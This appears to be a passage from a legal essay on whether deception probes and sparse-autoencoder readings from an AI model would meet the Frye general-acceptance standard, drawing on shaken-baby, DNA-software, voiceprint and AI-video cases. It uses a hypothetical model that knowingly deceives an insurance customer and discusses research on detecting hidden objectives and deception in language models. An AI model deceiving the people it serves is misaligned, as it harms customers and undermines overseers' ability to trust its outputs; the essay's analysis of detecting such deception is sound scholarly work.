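No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked a broad sample of machine learning researchers whether they consider probes, SAEs or other interpretability methods reliable. The closest is a survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, which had 43 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics. Its main results cover the 34 who had used methods for explaining a model after training. Four said they had used mechanistic interpretability in a recent project. When asked about difficulties, 15 (44%) said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Sixteen had chosen their method partly because it was popular, and ten because rigorous research supported it. Even so, 26 said the method had helped them moderately or significantly.

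These are users' opinions about usefulness, and people who liked the tools may have been more willing to respond. Still, the responses suggest that a judge should be careful about treating wide use as acceptance, since many users could not say whether the explanations were good.

An older survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), had a more suitable population: 327 active researchers in natural language processing, about 5% of those eligible. One question was whether most recent research on interpreting black-box models was "on the wrong track". The answers would not settle much in court, because somebody can think a field is heading the wrong way and still trust one of its tools. But many respondents must have been judging work they did not do. Only 31% listed interpretability and analysis among their subfields, yet on every question in the survey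 more than 80% took a side, although they could have said they were insufficiently informed.

### The problem of unfamiliarity

The main objection to the broad view is that most machine learning researchers have never used these methods, so their doubts may only reflect unfamiliarity, and their silence isn't evidence for or against them. Moshkovitz and colleagues counted papers on interpretability or explainability at two large conferences in 2025, and found 79 out of 2,871 at CVPR, which covers computer vision, and 108 out of 1,978 at ACL, which covers language. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) described mechanistic interpretability as the work of a small community that got limited attention from academics. It has attracted prominent outsiders since then. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review from November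 2026, has 27 authors, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning. But the involvement of prominent outsiders doesn't help a typical vision researcher assess a sparse autoencoder.

AI experts' knowledge can be uneven. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) reports that 58% of 111 AI experts had never heard of scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check) or knew only the name. Only 2% were that unfamiliar with logistic regression, a standard way of training a linear probe. Although the survey did not cover interpretability, these results suggest that the wider field may be well placed to assess the probe but not the latent.

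Defenders of the broad view can reply that judging whether a tool has been validated is easier than building it. A doctor can read a drug trial without being able to make the drug. Similarly, a researcher who has never written a saliency method can see what is wrong with a saliency map that stays the same when the model's weights are replaced with random ones.

This reply is mostly right, but validation can go wrong in technical ways too. Objecting that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the model required knowing how attention layers work, and a weakness in the randomization tests took about three years to come out. So the reply justifies listening to machine learning researchers who have studied the validation evidence and heard the specialists' criticisms of it, but not polling the whole field. The field would also be hard to define. Baker and Hobart (2025), in *Reference Guide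 on Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence for American judges, call AI "a fluid and expansive field".

### What the wider field would say about the flood case

The reading from the sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent is the easier of the two to decide. Most machine learning researchers have no opinion on SAE labels, and those who follow the subject know that SAEs have performed worse than simpler baselines on some tasks. The developer has to prove acceptance, so the judge should exclude this reading.

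On the present evidence, the judge should exclude the probe's score as well. The wider field accepts linear classifiers, but it doesn't accept that a classifier works on a new kind of data just because it worked on the old kind. The developer would need to test the probe on customer-service conversations in which a model is known to have deceived somebody, report how many of those the probe missed, and show that it detects deception better than a language model that only reads the transcript.

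It could also borrow an approach from Adebayo and colleagues, who thought it would work for any explanation method. The developer would train the same kind of probe on a copy of the model with random weights. If that probe separated honest from deceptive answers equally well, the original probe could be relying on the wording of the examples and not on anything the model had learned.

A developer with good results on all of this would probably find the wider field easier to persuade than the specialists, because machine learning researchers routinely accept classifiers that nobody can explain. They also tend to take the labels as given. If the developer's team labelled 1,000 answers "deceptive", a machine learning researcher can measure how well the probe reproduces those labels, but has no special knowledge of whether the labels match what a court means by knowingly misleading a customer.

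## The view that every field the claim rests on must accept it

Whether the labels are right is a question for another field, and the court in *Frye* looked to two fields, physiology and psychology. Some judges have since made it a rule that if a claim depends on several fields, the proponent must show acceptance in each. The fullest recent defence and criticism of this rule come from a case about shaken babies.

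### The ruling in *Nieves*

In February 2017, an 11-month-old boy in New Jersey had three seizure-like episodes within two weeks while his father, Darryl Nieves, was looking after him. The boy, born at 25 weeks, had bleeding around the brain and extensive bleeding in both retinas, but no bruises, fractures or neck injury. Gladibel Medina, a child abuse paediatrician, consulted several specialists, found no disease or accident that explained the symptoms, and diagnosed shaking. Prosecutors charged Nieves with aggravated assault and child endangerment. They brought similar charges against another father, Michael Cifelli, after Medina made the same diagnosis for his son.

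In *State v. Darryl Nieves* (2025), the New Jersey Supreme Court voted six to one to keep the diagnosis of shaken baby syndrome out of both trials. The state had adopted a standard close to *Daubert* in 2023, but the general acceptance test still applied because the case predated the change. According to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Bans 'Shaken Baby Syndrome' Evidence in Nationwide First* (2025), no other state had blocked the theory in cases where investigators found no other injury.

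Justice Pierre-Louis wrote for the majority that a claim can have more than one relevant scientific community. In *Olenowski II* (2023), the same court had counted both medicine and toxicology as relevant when it considered testimony by "drug recognition experts", police officers trained to judge whether a driver has taken drugs. When there are several communities, she wrote, the party offering the evidence must "clearly establish" acceptance in all of them, because approval by one field may be too narrow if the evidence also belongs to another.

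She then had to show that biomechanics, the study of forces acting on the body, was one of the relevant communities. She traced the diagnosis to a 1968 experiment by the neurosurgeon Ayub Ommaya, who secured anaesthetized monkeys to a wheeled carriage and struck it from behind to imitate a car crash at 30 miles per hour. Monkeys suffered bleeding in the head without a significant blow to it. In the early 1970s, two doctors cited this result when they proposed that shaking could injure a baby in the same way. Ommaya objected in 2002 that the doctors had not realized how fast his monkeys were going.

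The prosecutors accepted that biomechanics informed the diagnosis but argued that it was "not of coequal importance" with medicine. The majority answered that relevance has no degrees. Otherwise, Pierre-Louis wrote, a court might have to tell jurors to give testimony from a somewhat relevant field only 20 or 30 percent weight. This argument is weak because the judge decides whether a method is generally accepted and could weigh the fields without telling the jurors anything. A better argument for the same conclusion is that when a diagnosis needs two things to be true, being very sure of one does not make up for serious doubt about the other.

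The State had called no biomechanics expert and had conceded that biomechanical engineers disagreed about whether shaking alone could cause the injuries. Medina had also testified about this disagreement. The majority cited published studies as well, starting with one from 1987 in which researchers shook and struck dolls fitted with sensors. The average peak acceleration was about 9 g for shaking and 428 g for impact (1 g is the acceleration due to gravity), and the accelerations from shaking were well below those that had injured primates. The court found acceptance by "many in the medical community" but no general acceptance in biomechanics, so it excluded the diagnosis. It said prosecutors could try again under the newer standard if better evidence appeared.

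### Fifteen medical societies and six engineers

Justice Wainer Apter, the lone dissenter, thought the majority had replaced the scientists' judgment with its own. A 2018 consensus statement called the diagnosis scientifically non-controversial, and she listed 15 national and international medical societies that had endorsed it, including the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 67,000 members. A group of doctors had drafted the statement, and the societies' governing bodies had circulated it to their members for comments and revisions before publication. She wrote that no major scientific society had endorsed the evidence in the few earlier cases where the court had found no general acceptance, and that members of an acoustics society had voted 42–0 against the evidence in a voiceprint case.

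She counted six engineers on the other side. One, Chris Van Ee, testified for Nieves and had appeared for the defence in at least 70 similar cases. He conceded that he had never examined an infant. The other five had signed a brief. No society of biomechanical engineers had rejected the diagnosis. The majority had merged paediatrics, neurology, radiology, ophthalmology and several other specialties into one "medical/pediatric community", then given a few engineers a veto over it.

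The majority replied that it was relying on the State's concession and the published studies, not just on the six. That is a fair reply on the burden of proof, since prosecutors can hardly show acceptance in a field from which they called no witnesses. But engineers might withhold acceptance either because they have good evidence against a diagnosis or because they cannot test it, and Wainer Apter made a reasonable case that they could not test this one. The 1987 study used a doll with a hinged neck, so its head could tip only forwards and backwards. In 2017, researchers using a more flexible doll measured a peak about ten times as high, although Medina described their shaking as including some impact, such as the chin hitting the chest. Nobody knows how much acceleration injures a baby's brain, because nobody could ethically run the experiment that would settle it.

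The dissent also disputed the history. A French doctor described bleeding over the brain in infanticide cases in 1860, and a British surgeon attributed such bleeding to torn veins in 1914, so doctors had connected it with violence long before Ommaya's experiment. This is a real problem for the majority's argument from origins, but the majority did not need that argument. As the five engineers said in their brief, biomechanics bears on whether an adult can shake a baby hard enough to cause these injuries. If no adult can, the diagnosis is wrong regardless of which field it came from.

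What a claim depends on is therefore a better guide to the relevant communities than where it came from. Sparse autoencoders owe much to a 1990s theory of how the brain's visual system encodes images, but that is no reason to ask neuroscientists whether the developer's "deception" latent works.

Wainer Apter would have let the experts on both sides testify. She cited *People v. Lemons* (2024), in which the Michigan Supreme Court ordered a new trial for a defendant convicted in 2005 of killing an infant. The trial judge had refused to admit Van Ee's testimony. The Michigan court held that biomechanics could not be separated from the diagnosis and that doctors were not the judges of biomechanical research, and the New Jersey majority quoted this holding with approval. But in Michigan, recognizing the second field let an engineer testify and still allowed the prosecution to call its doctors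 at the new trial, while in New Jersey it reduced the testimony admitted.

Part of the reason is that Michigan follows a rule similar to *Daubert* and does not require general acceptance. SADO's *New Jersey Supreme Court opinion*, a commentary from Michigan's appellate public defenders, notes the difference but still urges Michigan lawyers to rely on the New Jersey ruling. If a judge handled the flood case as the Michigan court handled *Lemons*, an expert from a neighbouring field who doubted the probe would testify against it. Under the New Jersey rule, similar doubts across that field would keep the jury from hearing about the probe.

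### DNA software and computer science

The New Jersey majority took the phrase "cross-disciplinary validation" from *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey Appellate Division case much closer to interpretability. Police had arrested Pickett and another man after a fatal shooting in Jersey City. The DNA on the guns was unsuitable for traditional analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to the company behind TrueAllele, a program that interprets faint or mixed samples. The program reports a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the data fit two explanations: that a particular person contributed to the sample, or that someone unrelated did. TrueAllele linked Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask.

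Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code. The company offered to let an expert inspect it under supervision, taking only handwritten notes, with an automatic $1 million penalty for any breach. Its co-founder, Mark Perlin, estimated that reading the 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. Prosecutors pointed to 36 validation studies, but only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin was an author of six of those.

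In *Pickett*, the court said prosecutors had to show both that the method was valid and that the code carried it out correctly. Forensic DNA specialists might accept the method, but their approval "may be too narrow" because the testimony also involved computer science. The court ordered disclosure under a protective order and sent the case back. It did not find a lack of acceptance in either field, and Wainer Apter was right to say that the case does not by itself give computer scientists a veto.

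Upturn (2020), a group that works on technology and justice, had argued in a brief to the court that the second field matters because software engineering can introduce fatal flaws even when the underlying science is sound. The best example in the opinion is the Forensic Statistical Tool, a program that New York City's medical examiner used in thousands of prosecutions. Although the program had already been through validation studies, outside reviewers who obtained its code found that it dropped some DNA locations from the calculation without notifying the user.

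The court's other example, a rival program called STRmix, is less convincing. Its developers replied that code review had found none of the program's errors and that no error had affected a criminal trial (STRmix 2021). The court had acknowledged that testing caught the errors first. So code review sometimes finds what testing misses, but the evidence in *Pickett* does not show how often.

The flood case has the same two parts. Suppose the developer trained its probe on activations from layer 20, and a later software update made the monitor read layer 21. The score of 0.1 would then mean very little, even if every interpretability researcher accepted deception probes. To rule out such an error, the customer's experts would need the monitoring code, the probe's weights and the exact version of the model that answered the customer. The developer would probably object, as TrueAllele's owner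 did, that these are trade secrets.

### Wide use and acceptance as proof

A developer might try to avoid this requirement by pointing out that many companies already use probes. A defendant in Washington State made a similar argument about video software in *State v. Puloka* (2024), a triple-murder case. A bystander had taken a blurry video of about ten seconds of the shooting. According to Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels*, the defence hired a filmmaker with no forensic training, who sharpened the video with Topaz Video AI and Adobe Premiere Pro.

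Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* reports that cinematographers use the Topaz software widely, but this did not persuade the judge, who took the relevant community to be forensic video analysts. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington court rejects novel use of AI-enhanced video in trial* adds that the prosecution's expert told the court about changes to shapes and colours in the video, and about warnings on AI enhancement from a working group of law enforcement video examiners. The defence had the burden of showing acceptance among such examiners and did not meet it. SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024) quotes the judge's worry about "a time-consuming trial within a trial" over a process that nobody could peer-review.

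Filmmakers and forensic analysts can disagree about the software and both be right. A filmmaker wants a picture that looks sharp and does not mind if the program adds a plausible edge that the camera never recorded. In a murder trial, that edge might look like a gun. Cinematographers had accepted the software for making pictures, but nobody had asked them whether it was accurate enough to prove what somebody was holding.

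Wide use can still be some evidence that a method is reliable, but only if users would notice the kind of failure that matters in the case. People who navigate by satellite notice when the directions are wrong, while filmmakers have little reason to find out whether an added edge was really there. A company that monitors its model with a deception probe is in between. Its staff look into the alarms, so they learn how many are false, but they usually don't find out when the probe misses a deceptive answer. A thousand companies could therefore run such probes for a year and learn very little about misses, which are what matter in the flood case.

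*Puloka* also suggests a different way to choose the community. The judge looked to the people who use video to establish what happened, rather than working out which sciences image enhancement depends on. This approach is simpler than the New Jersey rule and often sensible, because such people know the standard of proof they have to meet. But it is hard to apply to interpretability. The nearest counterpart to forensic video analysts may be the outside evaluators who test models for companies and governments, but they mostly study how a model tends to behave. Hardly anybody works professionally on establishing what a model did in one recorded conversation. A judge who followed *Puloka* might therefore find no community able to accept the probe, in which case the developer would lose.

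### Which fields the developer's claim depends on

No court has determined which fields a reading from inside an AI model rests on, so this analysis extrapolates from *Nieves*. The developer wants to argue that because the probe's score was low and the latent was inactive, the model did not deceive the customer. Each candidate field can be tested by assuming its contribution is false and checking whether the argument fails.

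**Machine learning** is clearly one of the fields the claim rests on. It supplies the premise that a classifier trained on one set of conversations still works on conversations about flood insurance. If that premise is false, the court can learn nothing from the score. For the latent, machine learning must also supply the premise that the SAE has captured the model's deception in that particular unit.

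**Statistics** passes the test too. Suppose the developer tries the probe on 20 insurance conversations in which a model is known to have deceived someone, and it catches all 20. The true miss rate could still be almost 14%, because a probe that misses 14% of such cases would catch 20 in a row about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.049). A developer who reported a miss rate of zero would be making a mistake. But statisticians agree on how to do this calculation, so the developer should have no trouble showing that the method is accepted. The dispute would be over whether the developer had used enough examples and whether they resembled the case.

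Whether **causal inference**, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, belongs on the list depends on how the developer argues. The developer may not need it for the probe. A smoke alarm gives good warning of fires although smoke does not cause them, and a probe could similarly detect something that accompanies deception without contributing to it. That correlation is sufficient if the developer has tested the probe on enough conversations like the one in dispute. If it has tested the probe only on other material, it needs a reason to expect the correlation to hold in insurance conversations, and the best reason would be that the probe detects something the model uses when it deceives. Showing that requires causal inference, as does showing that the latent *is* the model's representation of deception.

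**Measurement theory** deals with whether a number measures what it is supposed to measure. Researchers in education and psychology developed much of it for things like intelligence tests, where no one can observe the trait directly to check the score. The developer's argument depends heavily on it. If the "deceptive" training examples are mostly cases where researchers told a model to lie, a probe could reproduce those labels perfectly and still miss a model that misleads customers for some other reason.

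The court in *Pickett* wanted to see the code partly because a likelihood ratio has no true value to check it against, whereas a breathalyser's reading can be checked against a blood sample. A deception score can be checked in some cases. Researchers know what the right reading is when they have instructed a model to lie, but when a model gives a customer a wrong answer on its own, they may not know whether it was deceiving or mistaken, which is what the probe is supposed to determine.

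Psychology mattered in *Frye* because Marston's test depended on a theory of what lying does to people. A probe uses no such theory. If everything psychologists believe about how people lie were wrong, the probe would still catch and miss the same answers. On this view, then, the claim does not rest on the psychology of lying, although psychologists may still be good witnesses about measurement. They have long had to deal with the difference between lies people tell on instruction and lies they choose to tell. A psychologist who says that "deception" is too strong a word for what the probe detects is raising an objection about measurement, which the developer has to answer.

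The developer does not have to show acceptance in philosophy of mind. If philosophers persuaded the judge that language models have no beliefs or intentions, the developer's conclusion would be true without the probe, because a thing without beliefs cannot deceive anybody. The customer's allegation that the model *knowingly* misled somebody would fail. So if anyone has to prove something about machine minds, it is the customer. A judge might well avoid the matter by treating "knowingly" as a legal term and defining it without reference to consciousness, much as courts attribute knowledge to corporations.

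The remaining fields for the probe are machine learning, statistics, measurement theory and, in some versions of the argument, causal inference. Computer science covers the software that took the reading. The developer would probably struggle most to win acceptance in measurement theory. Experts in that field would ask for evidence that scores stay low when a model is merely mistaken and rise when it is deceiving, across several ways of inducing deception.

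### Where the list stops

An obvious objection is that the list of required fields never ends. The probe's score also depends on the physics of computer chips and the rules of arithmetic. If either were wrong, the developer's argument would fail, so both pass the test for fields the claim rests on. Requiring acceptance in every such field would seem to make every trial involving a computer impossible.

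The objection is correct about the list, but the proponent doesn't have to prove acceptance of most of its entries. *Frye* applies to novel scientific methods, and nobody in the flood case would dispute arithmetic. The judge needs evidence of acceptance only for necessary premises that are seriously contested or too new to be settled. In *Nieves*, the diagnosis also depended on anatomy and optics, but nobody called an anatomist to prove basic facts about the eye.

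This makes the rule workable, but it gives the opposing side a reason to look for contested premises, and a clever lawyer can nearly always find somebody to contest one. The rule therefore needs a threshold. A sensible one would be that people in the field have studied the premise and published reasons for doubting it. The judge would then have more to assess than a hired expert's opinion. Biomechanics passes, because engineers had been running shaking experiments since 1987. A philosopher with a general argument that numbers cannot represent thoughts probably would not.

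A second problem remains even with a short list. Suppose each field would recognize a sound method 90% of the time. If five fields must accept the method and they judge independently, all five will do so only about 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power), and the court will exclude a sound method the other 41% of the time. The rule is much better at keeping out unsound methods. If each field would wrongly accept one 30% of the time, two independent fields would both do so only 9% of the time. Real fields read each other's work and tend to make the same mistakes, so both effects are smaller in practice. But each added field still makes it harder for any method to be admitted, so it matters whether a judge counts statistics as part of machine learning or treats measurement theory as separate from psychology.

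Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. In *Nieves*, the State wanted to convict a father on a diagnosis with no other physical evidence of abuse, and there are good reasons to make that difficult. The flood case is a civil dispute over money, and excluding a sound probe could leave an honest developer without its best evidence. A judge in that case could reasonably prefer the Michigan approach if the law allows it.

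The dissent's most sympathetic point also has less force for interpretability. Doctors cannot experiment by shaking babies, so the New Jersey rule arguably penalized them for lacking evidence that nobody could gather. The developer can make its own model deceive simulated customers thousands of times and give the transcripts to measurement experts to examine. If it has not done so, it has little reason to complain when one of the fields does not accept its claim.

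## The view that disinterested experts and sceptics must count

If the developer in the flood case ran those tests, a judge would still have to decide how far to trust them. The developer would have chosen the conversations, labelled the answers and calculated the miss rate while being sued. Several courts have decided that people with a stake in a method cannot establish its acceptance by themselves.

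### The policeman who built his career on voiceprints

A California court convicted Robert Kelly of extortion over threatening phone calls. The police had recorded two of the calls and sent the tapes, with a recording of Kelly, to Lieutenant Ernest Nash, head of the Michigan State Police's voice identification unit. Nash concluded that the voices matched. He was also the only witness who testified about whether scientists accepted voiceprints. In *Addison*, the appeals court had faulted the trial judge for relying on Nash's testimony as proof of general acceptance.

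Nobody doubted Nash's experience, which included preparing or reviewing 180,000 voiceprints and helping to design a two-year study of the technique at Michigan State University. But he had also testified for the technique across the country and belonged to several organizations that promoted it. In *People v. Kelly*, Richardson (1976) wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court that Nash had "virtually built his career" on the technique's reliability and might be too committed to it to describe the opposition fairly. Ideally, a judge would hear from a cross-section of the scientific community, including any opponents. Richardson noted that California judges can appoint experts themselves if the parties don't call them.

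The court praised Nash for claiming to speak only for people who used voiceprints, most of whom worked in law enforcement, and did not accuse him of dishonesty. He was qualified to explain how he compared two voices, but not to report what scientists in general thought of the comparison. An engineer who maintains the developer's deception probe would be in much the same position.

*Kelly* also describes a bribery case in which one outsider made a big difference. At a preliminary stage, the prosecution relied on Nash and on Oscar Tosi, the professor who ran the Michigan State study, and an appeals court found that experts familiar with voiceprints accepted them. The main change at the trial was in who testified. The defence called Peter Ladefoged, one of the professors from *Addison*, and the judge excluded the voiceprints.

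New Jersey's Supreme Court took a similar view in *Windmere, Inc. v. International Ins. Co*, a dispute between a company and its insurer over a fire. The insurer used voiceprints to compare the company's maintenance man with an anonymous caller who had reported the fire. One of its witnesses commanded the Michigan police unit. The other ran the business that had made the voiceprints, and had learned the technique from Lawrence Kersta, its leading early promoter. O'Hern (1987) called voiceprint analysis a "sole source industry" because almost all its experts had some connection with Michigan State University. The court had already been wary of this in *State v. Andretta* (1972), where it recalled refusing to accept voiceprints on Kersta's testimony alone and noted that scientists had since criticized his experiments.

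O'Hern contrasted the voiceprint evidence with that in an earlier breathalyser case, in which the State called seven experts, at least four of whom had no connection with the device or the police. This seems a sensible standard, since it lets developers testify without letting them make up the whole community.

He also noted that members of the Acoustical Society of America's speech communications section had voted 42–0 against the reliability of voiceprints. According to O'Hern, they voted that way because most articles on the subject were negative, so the vote was partly a summary of the literature and not 42 separate investigations. The vote is still good evidence against acceptance, because these people studied speech and presumably few of them made a living from voiceprints. The insurer won anyway, because the court thought its other evidence was enough.

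### TrueAllele and the developer's own studies

Courts have been much less strict about TrueAllele, the DNA program from *Pickett*. In a New York murder case, the police laboratory had too little usable data to calculate a statistic for the amplifier cord used to strangle the victim. TrueAllele produced a likelihood ratio of 5.88 billion, pointing to the defendant, John Wakefield. The program had undergone about 25 validation studies. Its developer, Mark Perlin, co-wrote most of them, and laboratories did four without him.

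DiFiore (2022), in *People v Wakefield*, called the worry about Perlin's role legitimate but upheld the finding of general acceptance. The journals had disclosed Perlin's interest, a state committee of DNA scientists had approved the program, and the State Police laboratory had tested it on mixtures with known contributors. The defence had called no expert at the hearing.

Judge Jenny Rivera agreed that the conviction should stand because the other evidence was overwhelming, but she thought the trial court should not have admitted TrueAllele's results. She wrote that disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it, and that the police laboratory had its own conflict because it had invested time and money in the program. In her view, independent experts had to examine the source code. She compared Perlin to a student who points to the right formula and gives an answer without showing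 any work, in an exam where the teacher doesn't know the answer either.

Two years earlier, the same court had taken a view closer to Rivera's. *People v. Williams*, a 2020 case unrelated to the Californian one about the Nalline test, concerned the Forensic Statistical Tool, a program that New York City's medical examiner both developed and used. The majority ruled that the trial judge should have held a hearing on the program, and that it needed support from people "with no professional interest in its acceptance". *The New York Court of Appeals Returns to Probabilistic Genotyping Software* (2022) points out that *Wakefield* posed a different question, because the trial judge in that case had held a hearing. But this doesn't fully explain the difference between the two decisions, since the *Williams* majority dismissed the state committee's approval as an "insular endorsement", while in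 *Wakefield* the same committee's approval counted in TrueAllele's favour.

The pattern goes beyond New York. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, found 24 proceedings with disputes over access to TrueAllele's source code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them. In 2015, an appeals court in California, where *Kelly* was decided, refused because it thought expert testimony and published studies, largely Perlin's, gave the defence enough information. Cen and colleagues call this reasoning circular, because the court uses the developer's evidence to deny outsiders the access they need to challenge it. But a refusal doesn't always mean that the court trusted the developer. Wakefield's lawyers, for instance, had asked for the code under a discovery rule that did not cover it.

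Courts could reasonably treat voiceprints and TrueAllele differently. A laboratory can mix the DNA of three volunteers, run TrueAllele and see whether it identifies them. If it does, Perlin's financial interest hardly matters. A voiceprint match depended on an examiner's judgment, so the examiner's commitment to the technique could affect every result. A court should therefore give less weight to a developer's word the more freedom the developer has in producing and scoring a result.

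In the flood case, software calculates the probe's score without human judgment, but somebody had to decide which training answers were deceptive. Outsiders also cannot create a sample of spontaneous deception the way they can mix DNA. The developer is therefore closer to Nash than to Perlin on that part of the claim.

### When the whole field has a stake

*Kelly* assumes that a more neutral observer exists, but there may not be one. In *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Johnson (2009) considered how a judge could handle a lawsuit to stop the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. A few people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Johnson observed that "every potential expert witness has a personal stake in the matter". Physicists had careers to protect, and anyone who believed the warnings was afraid of dying. Nearly 9,000 physicists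 were officially involved in experiments at CERN, the laboratory that built the collider, and CERN boasted that half the world's particle physicists did research there.

General acceptance doesn't help much in such a case, because physicists might have agreed that the collider was safe whether or not it was. Johnson thought courts could still assess the experts without redoing the physics, by looking at the potential for defective theory, faulty work, credulity and neglect, and bias and influence.

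Experts' acceptance of a method can be much weaker evidence that it is sound when they have a stake in it. Suppose, for illustration, that disinterested experts accept 90% of sound methods and 10% of unsound ones. A judge who starts at even odds should be 90% confident that a method is sound after learning that they accept it. If experts with a stake accept 95% of sound methods and 60% of unsound ones, their acceptance should leave the judge only about 61% confident (0.95 divided by 1.55). But if they reject a method, the chance that it is unsound is about 89% (0.40 divided by 0.45). An interested community's criticism can therefore be strong evidence even when its approval is weak evidence, which is a good reason to take Google DeepMind's criticism of its own work on sparse autoencoders seriously.

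A community with a stake in a question can still be right about it. The physicists who said the collider was safe had a stake in running it, and its years of operation have shown that they were right.

AI companies resemble CERN in some ways. They build the models, pay for much of the research on them, and would offer the readings in court. But most of the researchers who wrote the 2025 review of open problems worked outside the large AI companies, which suggests that interpretability is less concentrated than particle physics was. Researchers outside the companies can still have a stake. Someone at a small nonprofit may depend on a company for access to its models, or hope to work there later.

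A developer's interests also change with its situation. A developer that uses a probe to monitor its own model has good reason to find out how often the probe misses deception, but once a customer sues, it would rather not know. A judge should therefore give more weight to validation work that the developer did before the dispute, especially if the results were embarrassing.

### What outsiders can examine in 2026

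Much independent work is possible. Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the numbers that define it, and train probes or SAEs on its activations. Google DeepMind has released a large collection of SAEs for its open Gemma models. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project based at Northeastern University, lets researchers run experiments inside large open models without owning the hardware. Interpretability methods are therefore not normally like the medical examiner's DNA program, which only its inventor could try.

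This could easily be the situation in the flood case, though. Commercial models usually return text, not activations, so the customer's experts could not take the probe's reading themselves. Developers give selected evaluators closer access, but on negotiated terms. Cen and colleagues list seven things that AI companies tend to have and their opponents lack: access to models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. They also warn that a company may update or retire the model before anyone examines it. Independent results on an open model would show that deception probes can work, but would not establish that the probe in this case worked.

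Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often stand in for another. That suggests a test for the flood case that would be fairly easy to run. The customer's expert writes several hundred insurance conversations, some designed to lead the model to deceive and others to lead it to answer honestly. The developer runs them through the model version that answered the customer and records the probe's scores. People who have not seen the scores then decide which answers were deceptive. This lets the developer keep its weights secret without also letting it choose the test.

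### Doubts about accuracy and doubts about value

Interpretability has prominent critics, and a court seeking a cross-section of opinion would probably hear about them. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a 2025 article by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott, is the broadest attack. They argue that large AI models are complex systems, like the weather or a brain, and that nobody should expect to reduce one to an explanation short enough for a person to follow. They say that many years of effort and a series of once-promising methods have produced little. They would rather study models from the top down, starting with overall behaviour and patterns spread across many activations, than piece together mechanisms from small parts.

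Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, complained in his 2023 series of posts *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* that the field rarely produces anything an engineer would use. He wrote that researchers demonstrated methods on toy problems or hand-picked examples and seldom checked whether they could compete with other tools on a practical task. One test he favoured was to plant a hidden flaw in a network and see whether an interpretability tool helps somebody find it. Casper also co-wrote the 2025 review, so a judge who consulted only specialists would still hear from him.

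Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to explaining black boxes at all when the stakes are high. In her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she argued that an explanation cannot match the original model perfectly, because it would then be the same model and the original would be unnecessary. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user may not know which. She recommends models that people can understand from the start, and argues that these are often just as accurate.

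Only some of this bears on general acceptance. Someone can believe that mechanistic interpretability is a poor use of researchers' time and still accept that a particular probe catches 95% of deceptive answers. The court's question is whether the method is reliable for its use in the case.

By that standard, Hendrycks and Hiscott's article is mostly about value. It might help the developer a little, since a probe that reads one pattern across thousands of activations is close to what they recommend. Their argument is more damaging to the "deception" latent, which is meant to be a small, meaningful part.

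Casper's complaint was originally about value, but it also applies to accuracy, because a method that nobody has tested against a known answer has no known error rate. Rudin's argument is about accuracy, but it applies best to a simplified model that imitates a complicated one. A probe doesn't imitate the language model's answers, so its errors are ordinary classification errors that researchers can count. Rudin might ask why the insurer used a language model to tell people whether their policy covered floods when a simple table would have done. That is a good question for the trial, but it doesn't affect whether the probe's score is admissible.

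Researchers reply to Rudin that nobody knows how to build a fully transparent model that can converse as well as a large language model, and to Hendrycks and Hiscott that a partial explanation can still be useful. They can answer Casper by pointing to experiments such as Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, with SAEs among their tools, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. This is close to the kind of test Casper wanted, but a company with a stake in the result ran it, and the successful teams also had the training data, so their success was only partly due to SAEs.

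Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, conceded more. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, also from 2025, he defended the methods as one useful layer of protection among several, but did not expect them to show with high reliability that a model is not deceptive. His concession matters more for the flood case than anything the outside critics wrote, because it concerns accuracy and the developer's intended use, and because Nanda had good reason to be optimistic.

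### How much disagreement is too much

No court requires unanimity. O'Hern quoted an earlier New Jersey decision's remark that nearly every scientific discovery "has its detractors and unbelievers". But the 2020 *Williams* decision repeated the rule that "some support" is not enough. Judges have disagreed about cases between these extremes. In *Lykus*, the Massachusetts voiceprint case, the majority admitted the evidence despite knowing that some scientists had serious reservations, while the dissent thought that such opposition ruled out general acceptance.

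*Williams* is the best example of a dispute serious enough to matter. Besides the software, the case concerned a way of analysing tiny amounts of DNA by copying them through 31 cycles instead of the usual 28. The prosecution said that New York courts had admitted such evidence 140 times. The defence produced an expert's statement and ten articles and comments questioning the technique. Bruce Budowle, a leading DNA scientist, and his co-authors said in the title of one article that the technique had yet to achieve "general acceptance". Budowle's university laboratory used it, but only to identify missing persons. The court found a "marked conflict" among scientists and held that the trial judge should have investigated it. The earlier rulings did not help the prosecution, because about ten of them relied on a single decision, which relied on a laboratory's support for its own process.

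DiFiore, who later wrote *Wakefield*, agreed that a hearing was necessary but thought the majority was too harsh on the laboratory. Her narrower concern was that the laboratory seemed to have validated the technique on mixed samples only down to 25 picograms (trillionths of a gram), while one sample in the case contained 17.2. Scientists who accept a method within its tested range need not accept it outside that range, and the same applies to a deception probe that nobody has tested on insurance conversations.

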